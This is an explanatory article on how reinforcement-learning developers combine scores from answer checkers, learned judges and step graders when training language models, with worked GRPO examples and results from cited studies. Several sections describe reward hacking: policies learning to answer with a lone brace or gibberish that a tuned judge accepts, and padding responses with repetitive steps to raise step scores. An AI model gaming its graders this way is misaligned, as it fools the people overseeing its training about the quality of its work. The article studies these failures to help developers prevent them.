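# Resolving disagreements between the graders of one AI model

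## What the graders are and how their scores become one training signal

Large language models first learn by predicting text. Developers later train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores the responses, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. A grader can be a program, another model or a person, and many training runs use several. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the model Kimi k1.5, whose reward combined programs that verify answers, models that predict quality, and a term for length. Graders often disagree about the same response. The algorithm takes only one number per response, so developers settle these disagreements in advance, knowingly or not, when they choose the rule for combining the scores.

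### One response, four scores

Suppose a prompt asks the model to simplify 16/64. The model responds that the digit 6 appears above and below the line, so the sixes cancel to leave 1/4, which is 0.25. The answer is right, but the method is invalid because it would also turn 12/24, which is 1/2, into 1/4.

An outcome grader scores only the final result. Here it might be a language model that compares the final answer, 0.25, with the reference answer, 1/4, and gives 1 because they are equal. A rule-based checker is a fixed program that accepts or rejects. The crudest kind compares strings of characters, and it gives 0 because "0.25" and "1/4" are different strings. A step grader, which the literature calls a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning. It gives 1 for spotting the sixes, 0 for cancelling them, and 1 for converting to a decimal. A human rater using a five-point scale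 might give 2 because the explanation would mislead a pupil, or, when busy, might give 4 because the response is short and tidy.

These categories overlap. Most rule-based checkers in maths check only the final answer, so they are also outcome graders. The language model that compares answers is also a learned judge, the general term for a trained model that scores responses, either with a number (a reward model) or with a written verdict.

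The graders fail in different ways. Shen and colleagues describe rule-based checkers as precise inside their domain but brittle outside it. Reward models work on more tasks, but they learned from a finite set of human choices and become unreliable on responses unlike the ones in that set. A language model acting as judge can grade almost any task, but it can favour long or flattering responses, and its scores can change with the wording of its instructions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how outcome graders give the same score to a careful deduction and a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning.

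OpenAI's developer guide shows how simple the combining step can look in practice. It describes graders that check strings, measure text similarity, run Python code or query a model, each returning a grade between 0 and 1. (OpenAI is now retiring the feature.) A "multigrader" combines several of these grades into one score, using a formula that, according to OpenAI's reference page, goes in a single field. That formula has to express any view the developers hold about which grader to trust.

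### Three sources of disagreement

The string matcher and the outcome grader both check whether the final answer, 0.25, is correct, and they disagree because the string matcher gets it wrong. The remedy is to repair the string matcher or let the outcome grader overrule it. Averaging their scores would give the response 0.5, which is the wrong score whether the answer is correct or not.

The outcome grader and the step grader are both right, because the developers gave them different questions. The outcome grader scores the answer, which is correct, while the step grader scores the derivation, which is not. More checking won't make the scores agree, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a sound derivation relative to a correct answer.

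An engineer who wanted the number would be satisfied with the response, but a teacher who wanted something to show a class would not. They may agree about every fact, including the bad step, and still score the response differently because they want different things. Better measurement wouldn't resolve this disagreement, and neither would a better theory of what makes a good derivation, because the open question is whose wishes the model should serve and when.

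Some researchers treat competing objectives as if each were a party to a vote or a negotiation. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that voting rules exist to trade off the interests of separate people, and that nothing guarantees the resulting compromise is one any user wants. However, when several stakeholders have their own preferences over the same objectives, a system does have to balance what each of them gets.

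In real training data the three sources are mixed together. A developer who sees only a human's low score for a maths response can't tell whether the human misread the response, judged the explanation when the other grader looked only at the answer, or prefers longer responses.

### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning on a reward repeats a short loop:

1. The policy, which is the model in training, receives a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from the probabilities it assigns.
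2. The graders score the response, and an aggregation rule turns their scores into one number, the reward.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of well-rewarded responses become more probable and those of badly rewarded ones less so.
4. The loop starts again with new prompts and the updated policy.

In symbols, the algorithm tries to raise the expected reward. Shen and colleagues derive the direction of the adjustment, here for a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$:

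$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The reward $R$ appears only as a multiplier. If a step grader penalizes the cancelled sixes, the model receives only a somewhat smaller number, which the same arithmetic would have produced for a response that was merely too long.

The raw reward makes a poor multiplier. If every score is positive, the algorithm pushes up every response it samples, good or bad. What matters is whether a response did better than the policy usually does on that prompt, and this difference is the advantage. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), estimates the usual result with a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same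 prompt, 64 of them in that work, and compares each with the rest:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version for step graders. It standardizes all the step scores in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the standardized scores from its own step onward.

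The form of reward commonly used today is also the simplest. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if a checker finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the 16/64 prompt, and the step grader gives each response the score of its worst step. The table shows each response's reward and advantage under three choices of grader.

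| Response | String matcher | Outcome grader | Half outcome, half step grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16, writes "1/4" | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.51) |
| Cancels the sixes, writes "0.25" | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.5 (+0.30) |
| Divides 64 by 16, writes "4" | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Miscalculates, writes "1/8" | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.90) |

With the string matcher, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. Replacing the string matcher with the outcome grader changes only one of the four scores, but it changes all four advantages. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt. The right-hand column shows the result of adding a step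 grader. Although the step grader rejects the cancelled sixes outright, training still makes that response more likely, because its score of 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.375.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects disagreements, because it removes the scale of the rewards. A group that scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 gets practically the same advantages as one that scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all the rewards are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and implementations either skip the group or add a small constant to the denominator, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the reward comes almost entirely from an answer checker, with a small share from a learned judge, the checker's scores cancel whenever every response in the group is correct. The judge's scores then determine the entire update, at close to full strength, however small the judge's weight.

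### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting a grader's errors instead of doing the task better. For example, if a string matcher accepts any response that contains the reference answer, a policy could raise its reward by listing twenty candidate answers to every problem. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is a weaker example, because the same trick gives a wrong answer for 12/24, so training on varied prompts would tend to remove it. Grader errors are dangerous when exploiting them keeps earning reward across varied prompts.

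*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It calls a proxy reward, the one used in training, unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, the one the designers care about. Hardly any proxy meets this condition. If any policy is allowed, including random ones, the condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant or when both rank all policies identically. The definition therefore doesn't separate safe graders from unsafe ones. Graders differ in how far a given amount of training moves a given policy into behavior that the grader and the designers judge differently.

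Wang and colleagues describe that process. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually means better work. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward responses that are rare in the grader's training data. For those responses, the score depends mostly on surface features such as length. A grader's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy late in training, because by then the policy has been optimized toward responses the grader gets wrong.

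*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, where the scoring is reasonable but the model finds a glitch that lets it bypass the task. The paper acknowledges that the line between them is fuzzy. Developers need to change what they reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. To detect either problem, they can also score the model with a held-out grader, whose scores never enter the reward, and check whether the reward rises while the held-out score stalls or falls.

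### What a weighted sum can and cannot choose

When graders measure different things, each response gets a list of scores, and two lists can't always be ranked. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies this problem. One option dominates another if it scores at least as well with every grader and strictly better with at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. Moving along the front raises one grader's score only by lowering another's, so choosing among these options requires a further judgement about what matters.

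The usual way to supply that judgement is to take a weighted sum of the graders' scores, with a fixed weight for each grader. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call this the dominant practical workaround, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most work in the area reduces the rewards to one number, sometimes after normalizing each separately. Hayes and colleagues object to the workflow that often follows, in which an engineer sets weights, trains the model, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the weights. The engineer tries only a few of the possible weightings, and doubling an objective's weight does not double the result on that objective. Whoever tunes the reward also ends up making a decision that belongs to the people affected.

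Some responses on the Pareto front lose however the weights are tuned. Suppose one grader scores a maths explanation for rigour and another for how easily a beginner can follow it. The policy can write a rigorous proof that scores (1, 0), a friendly analogy that scores (0, 1), or a plain sketch with its main step justified, which scores (0.4, 0.4). None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If rigour has a weight of $w$ and ease a weight of $1-w$, the totals are $w$ for the proof, $1-w$ for the analogy and 0.4 for the sketch. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the sketch always loses. On a graph, the sketch lies below the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). A sketch that scored (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line, and weights near one half would select it.

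Because of this loss, GRPO makes the model less likely to produce the balanced sketch. In a group of these three responses, the mean reward is 1.4/3, or about 0.47, whatever the weights, so the balanced sketch always has a negative advantage. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.5 for each extreme and 0.4 for the balanced sketch, and the advantages are +0.71 and −1.41.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) presents this limit as a provable failing of fixed weights in language-model training. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose at random. The two results are compatible because allowing random choice changes which policies are Pareto-optimal. A policy that writes the proof half the time and the analogy half the time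 averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the sketch with both graders, so the sketch is no longer on the front and the weighted sum doesn't have to find it. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours random policies, because they can reach average outcomes that no deterministic policy can.

Language models do choose at random, but each student still gets only one explanation, either a proof the student cannot follow or an analogy that proves nothing. The scores balance only when averaged over many responses. The reward also gives training no reason to settle on an even split, because with equal weights "always the proof", "always the analogy" and every mixture of them all total 0.5. Qiu and colleagues note that a weighted sum cannot distinguish policies whose average scores lie on a line where the total is constant. If $w$ is 0.51, writing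 the proof every time scores highest.

Let $u$ be a function that turns a list of scores into its worth to the user. One method is to average the scores over many runs and then apply $u$, which Hayes and colleagues call scalarised expected returns. The other is to apply $u$ to each run and then average, which they call expected scalarised returns. A commuter with a relaxed employer can use the first method, since early days make up for late ones. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival has to use the second, and so does a patient who will undergo a treatment once. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two methods always agree, so a weighted sum cannot express the difference between them. If $u$ is the lower of the two scores, the methods can disagree. The half-and-half mixture is then worth 0.5 by the first method and 0 by the second, while the sketch is worth 0.4 by both.

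In GRPO, the aggregation rule works on one response at a time, so a non-linear rule automatically counts in the second way. If the lower of the two scores replaces the weighted sum, the three rewards become 0, 0.4 and 0. The sketch then has an advantage of +1.41 and the extremes have −0.71 each, which reverses the signs of the earlier result. Gates, hard constraints and products of scores are other alternatives to the plain sum. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticizes the sum because it lets a gain in user satisfaction offset a breach of safety or privacy, and these alternatives address that problem. However, they also make the reward more sensitive to grader errors. Under the lower-of-two rule, the string matcher that rejected "0.25" would have reduced the reward for a correct answer to zero, whatever the other grader's score.

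## A rule-based checker against a learned judge on whether a maths answer is right

When a string matcher rejects "0.25" and a learned judge accepts it, one of them is wrong, because both are assessing whether the answer is correct. The disagreement is hard to settle because neither grader is better in every respect. Checkers' errors tend to be false negatives (rejecting right answers), while judges' errors tend to be false positives (accepting wrong ones).

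Precision and recall measure these errors separately. A grader's precision is the share of its accepted answers that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. A checker that insists on a character-for-character match has high precision and low recall. A judge that accepts everything has perfect recall, but its precision is only the share of all answers that are right.

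### How often each grader is wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had several models answer problems from four maths collections that developers use for training. They then asked GPT-4o to label each of the 8,000 responses against the reference answer. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

On responses from the strongest model, three widely used checkers all had a precision of about 99% or more. The crudest comes with the training library Verl and mostly matches strings. Its recall averaged 86%, compared with 93% for a Hugging Face checker that parses mathematical notation. Typical of the correct answers wrongly rejected was 45° where the reference was π/4. Recall also fell as the models improved, apparently because strong models solve problems whose answers can take many forms. On general science questions, recall dropped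 to between 35% and 58%. A checker that is adequate early in training may therefore become inadequate as the model improves.

Some of this loss looks avoidable. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and tested four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Stray spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Hugging Face's checker in its default setting, and a trailing full stop was enough to fail an answer. A developer can fix these failures without a learned judge. But some kinds of rewrite are more common than others in models' real answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted real rejections of right answers by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference, which is much harder to write rules for.

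Xin also found a checker that accepts some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, and any off-by-one error on a larger answer.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, ran a harder test on 750 responses to 250 problems chosen for their awkward answers. One of their graders, AceMath-7B-RM, is a reward model that outputs a number, so whether it accepts a response depends on the threshold the developer sets.

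| Grader | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl's simple checker | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Verl's version of math_verify | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| The math_verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier, a judge trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

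Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall, and even the strict setting accepts nearly a fifth of the wrong answers. These rates depend on the test answers as well as the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, cites a test in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot.

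### Letting a rejected answer appeal

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid grader that sends every response to the checker first. It marks a response correct if the checker accepts it, and otherwise uses the judge's verdict.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are right, and the checker accepts 430 of them and nothing else. The judge reviews the other 570, of which 70 are right. Assume its recall on these is 50% and its precision is 70%, the figures Huang and colleagues measured for a small judge on one of their four collections. The judge then accepts 35 of the 70 right answers, and since those make up 70% of what it accepts, it also accepts 15 wrong ones. Together, the checker and judge accept 480 responses, 465 of them right. Their recall is higher than the checker's alone, at 93% rather than 86%, but their precision is 96.9% rather than 100%.

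Training with the hybrid raised maths scores more than training with Hugging Face's checker alone. Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B once with each. The model averaged 41.0 on six maths benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the checker and 57.3 after training with the hybrid, taking the best checkpoint from each run. The judge added 25.7% to the training time because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

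TinyV uses the same appeal with a judge that answers only "True" or "False", which adds 6%. Xu and colleagues first examined 226,000 rejections by a common checker and found that 38.5% were of right answers. (This is a share of rejections, not of right answers, so the matching figure in the example above is 70 of 570, or 12%.) Adding the appeal raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.82 to 54.46, and that of its maths-trained version from 57.17 to 59.97. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had assembled from problems that checkers get wrong. On each of the other three, its score rose by at most a point or fell slightly.

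Both systems accept a response if either grader accepts it. The alternative is to accept only if both do. On one collection in Huang and colleagues' results, the checker accepted 93.5% of the right answers, the small judge alone accepted 77.4%, and the hybrid accepted 96.8%, so about 74% must have been accepted by both graders. Requiring both would discard about a quarter of the right answers to catch the roughly one in 200 of the checker's acceptances that were wrong.

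The "both" rule is more attractive when the checker's acceptances are unreliable, because a trick must fool both graders to earn the reward, while fooling one is enough under the "either" rule. A developer who has to use the checker that passes 10,001 for 10,000 might reasonably want a judge to confirm its acceptances on large numbers, though fixing the tolerance would be easier.

### Why training moves toward the fifteen wrong answers

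In the worked example, the hybrid still rejects 35 right answers and now accepts 15 wrong ones. If such errors fell at random, the exchange would be a good one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader that errs at fixed rates. On average, a right answer earns the true positive rate (TPR, the same thing as recall), and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate (FPR, the share of wrong answers accepted). GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the difference can teach the policy anything:

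$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

The policy improves if $J$ is positive, with errors mainly slowing it down, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. The checker alone has a $J$ of 0.86. The hybrid accepts 93% of the right answers and 15 of the 500 wrong ones, so its $J$ is higher, at 0.93 − 0.03 = 0.90. Experiments with random noise confirm that training can tolerate some errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that noise rates of up to 20% lowered a programming model's performance by about one percentage point.

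A judge's errors are systematic, however. Suppose all 15 wrong responses are a single opening brace, "{", which the judge always accepts. A brace then earns a reward of 1 on any prompt, while the other 985 responses earn 465/985, or 0.47, on average. If the policy writes seven honest failures and one brace on a hard prompt, the brace gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. The policy then writes more braces, and since the trick doesn't depend on the question, practice on one prompt carries over to the rest. Eventually every response is a brace, and learning stops because all the rewards are equal.

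The 35 right answers that the hybrid rejects have a different effect. The policy loses reward for writing an answer one way, but it can regain that reward by writing the same answer another way. False positives and false negatives both push the policy toward whatever the graders accept, but when the policy avoids a false negative by rewriting its answer, the answer is still right.

Huang and colleagues saw almost the same thing. They fine-tuned their small judge on about 20,000 examples whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's, which raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When they used this judge in the hybrid, the reward rose sharply around iteration 450, while GPT-4o's scores for the same responses kept falling. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the 55.0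 reached with the checker alone. On a second training set, it scored 55.5 against the checker's 58.7, so adding a judge that was more accurate on fixed data made the trained model worse.

The policy did not exploit the untuned judge, and it isn't clear why. In a separate test, that judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, not far below the tuned judge's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit it, but this is hard to reconcile with a trick that only requires typing one character.

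Part of the answer may lie in what the policy happens to try early in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact grader and used it to train models on arithmetic. In one run, the grader accepted any response containing "Certainly", and the model levelled off at 64.3% accuracy, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected. When the trigger was "python" instead, accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% for clean training. "Certainly" introduced ordinary working, while "python" led the model to write pretend code and invent its output. The outcome depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on whether responses containing it were better or worse than average.

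False negatives did far less harm, even in an extreme case. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, in general, the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They consider this a good reason to prefer rules where rules work, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did.

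The evidence from Huang and colleagues has a weakness, because their referee, GPT-4o, is also a learned judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task where the true reward for each response is known exactly. Training against a grader that leaned toward acceptance lowered the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and a second lenient grader with a different design did worse.

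A larger judge helps only somewhat. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B was fooled by 1.2% of tricks on average, but its maths-trained counterpart was fooled by 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of another set of tricks. A judge that gives its verdict directly is more promising, because it writes no reasoning for a trick to steer. xVerify-3B, which works this way, was fooled by at most about 1% of tricks of the main kinds, and the reward it gave in training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. However, that was a single run, and general-verifier, which does write out its reasoning and was fooled by over a quarter of the tricks in one category, was not hacked during training either.

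### Letting the judge rank but not overrule

Tao and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, gave the judge a smaller job. In their system HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the checker sorts the responses to a prompt into accepted and rejected, and a reward model ranks the responses within each of those sets. If $s$ is a response's score from the reward model, its reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the checker rejects it} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the checker accepts it} \end{cases}$$

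The minimum and maximum are taken over the response's own set, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 or 0.1. With 0.1, rejected responses earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so the two ranges do not overlap.

Here are four responses to the 16/64 prompt. The checker is the string matcher, and the judge's scores are invented. The hybrid column assumes the judge accepts any response scoring above 7. Advantages are in brackets.

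| Response | Judge's score | Checker alone | HERO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, "1/4" | 8 | 1 (+1.00) | 1.1 (+1.18) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Muddled working, "1/4" | 5 | 1 (+1.00) | 0.9 (+0.78) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Clear working, "0.25" | 9 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.1 (−0.78) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Wrong answer, "4" | 1 | 0 (−1.00) | −0.1 (−1.18) | 0 (−1.73) |

The "0.25" response is right, and the judge gives it the highest score. HERO still makes it less likely, though by slightly less than the checker alone would. HERO cannot rank an answer that the checker wrongly rejected above one it accepted, but the hybrid can. If the response were instead a brace that the judge mistakenly scored just as high, the numbers would be the same, but HERO would be making a wrong answer less likely while the hybrid rewarded it.

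Tao and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the checker handles well. On two sets of hard-to-verify problems, with GPT-4o as the grader, HERO averaged 66.3, against 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. On one of those sets, a plain weighted sum reached between 60.2 and 61.4 depending on the weights, about the same as the checker's 61.0 and well below HERO's 73.2. So the gain came from how HERO combines the scores. A reward model ten times larger made little difference.

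Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected responses. Grading them more finely, while leaving accepted ones at a flat 1, raised the score on hard-to-verify problems from 62.2 to 68.4. HERO is also most vulnerable here, because the checker's verdict is final only when it has accepted at least one response. Suppose the checker rejects all four responses to a prompt and the judge scores them 9, 5, 3 and 1. Their rewards are only 0.1, 0, −0.05 and −0.1, but after GRPO's rescaling the top response gets an advantage of +1.52. That is more than any response in the table received, even though this one may be wrong.

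(HERO also multiplies the reward by a weight that is larger for prompts on which the judge's scores vary widely. Taken literally, that would do nothing in standard GRPO, which removes the scale of the rewards. Since the weighting did improve the results, the code presumably applies it to the advantages.)

Results on harder training data fit this account. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems whose solutions the checker had rejected, HERO scored 56.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 54.2 for the checker and 53.7 for the reward model. On easily checked tests it scored 56.8, again close to the reward model's 55.1. Because the checker accepted few answers that could anchor the ranking, HERO probably behaved much like the reward model. It still seems to have had some protection against hacking, because the reward model on its own was eventually hacked on such data. The average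 score the reward model gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

### Choosing which verdict is final

Neither team tested the other's rule, and they used different models and benchmarks, so comparing 57.3 with 66.3 doesn't show which rule is better. The choice depends on which error is more common and more dangerous for the problems at hand. If the checker misses many right answers and the judge resists tricks, the appeal recovers reward that would be lost under HERO. If the judge is easy to fool, HERO limits the damage on every prompt where the checker accepts at least one response.

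On the remaining prompts, the two rules are similar, since both leave the whole update to the judge. Such prompts are common. Early in one of the training runs that Xu and colleagues studied, the checker found no right response on half of the prompts, compared with 35% for stronger graders. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's mistakes on responses to the same prompt tend to occur together, especially when the answer has a complicated form. A checker that can't read a correct matrix or interval in one response will probably reject the other correct responses in the group too.

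For problems with plain numerical answers, a developer may not need a learned judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with each kind of grader and found that a strong judge mattered most when the training answers were hard to verify. The judge GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.24% agreement on the paper's test of graders, but accuracy on fixed data misled Huang and colleagues about their tuned judge.

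A judge can also estimate how often the checker is wrong, without ruling on individual responses. In one method that Gupta and Joshi review, a small judge looks at about 10% of the checker's rejections to make this estimate, and the training algorithm corrects its updates for that rate. With planted formatting errors, this raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points, about what the hybrid and TinyV achieved. The correction assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected, which is less plausible when errors cluster. Nobody has yet tested the correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

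## A step grader against an answer checker in maths training

An answer checker and a step grader can disagree when bad reasoning leads to a right answer, as in cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, or when mostly sound reasoning leads to a wrong one. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes an example of the second case, in which a model had to maximize a fraction made from four positive numbers. The model assumed that the maximum occurs when all four are equal, worked carefully from there and answered 3/4, when the right answer is about 0.81. A step grader still gave the response 0.736, because most steps looked plausible on their own.

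Both graders can be right about the same response, as with 16/64. But a step grader is also a learned model, so a low step score on a right answer may reflect bad reasoning or only a mistake by the grader.

### From choosing responses to training on steps

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison between supervising the steps of a solution and supervising only its answer. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a step grader on people's labels of individual steps. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such step graders clearly beat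 outcome graders at picking the best of many finished responses.

Many teams have since replaced the human labels with automatic ones. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. More importantly, developers now try to train policies on step scores. A policy in training can adapt to its grader, which can't happen when the grader only picks among finished responses. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek-R1's developers listed step graders among their unsuccessful attempts. Much of the later work looks for ways to use step scores without the policy learning to exploit them.

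### Adding the scores or filtering with them

Ye and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Illinois, first measured how often right answers come from bad reasoning. They sampled 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and had the language model Claude audit them. Of the responses with right answers, 26.28% contained flawed reasoning. In one example, a model had to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It began by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest, which gives no information because the sides would differ anyway. It still gave the right number of weighings, two.

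Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), uses the step grader only to choose which responses the policy learns from:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, twice as many as the update will use.
2. The answer checker sorts them into right and wrong.
3. The step grader scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each response. A large penalty removes right answers that have only one step or at least 30.
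4. PROF decides how many right and wrong responses to keep. The total is four, with the split as close to two and two as the sample allows.
5. It keeps the right answers with the highest step averages and the wrong answers with the lowest.
6. GRPO trains on these four, with rewards from the answer checker alone.

(Taken literally, the published formula would keep the wrong answers with the best steps, because it flips the sign of their scores and then keeps the lowest. The description in words is clear, so this is probably a slip of notation.)

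Suppose five of the eight responses are right, with step averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the one at 0.4 is the response that cancels the sixes. The three wrong responses average 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. PROF keeps the right responses at 0.9 and 0.8, which each get an advantage of +1, and the wrong ones at 0.5 and 0.2, which each get −1. It drops the other four, so the policy learns nothing from the response that cancels the sixes or from the wrong one at 0.7, whose steps were mostly sound.

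Ye and colleagues compared this with the common practice of adding the average step score, weighted by 0.8, to the answer checker's reward. They also tried a version of PROF that filters only the right answers by step score and drops wrong ones at random. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer checker alone | Step scores added | PROF, right answers only | PROF, both groups |
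|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the step scores made all three models worse than using the answer checker alone. The policy had learned to write long responses full of repetitive steps, which raise the average score. Suppose a response has four steps that score 0.9 and one bad step that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.74. If the policy adds fifteen harmless restatements that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.90, even though the bad step remains. When the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the answer checker scores them all the same, so this padding can determine the whole update. Response length grew out of control in these runs, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly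 toward zero.

Filtering removes most of the incentive to pad, because a higher step score earns no extra reward once a response is in the batch. Some incentive remains, because a higher step score makes a response more likely to get into the batch. When Ye and colleagues sampled more responses per problem but kept only four, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The decline came later when they filtered only the right answers. That version was also the only one to beat the answer checker on LLaMA, whose responses differ from those of the Qwen family, which the step grader came from.

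The gain on the 7B model is modest, at 1.8 points, and uneven. The score on the AMC 2023 competition rose from 64.4 to 70.9, but the score on the harder AIME 2024 fell from 20.6 to 17.5. PROF also needs more computation, because it samples twice as many responses and runs the step grader on all of them, but it kept a lead of nearly 2% when Ye and colleagues matched the total computation. Random filtering barely improved on plain GRPO, so the step scores seem to account for some of the gain.

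### How much the reasoning improved

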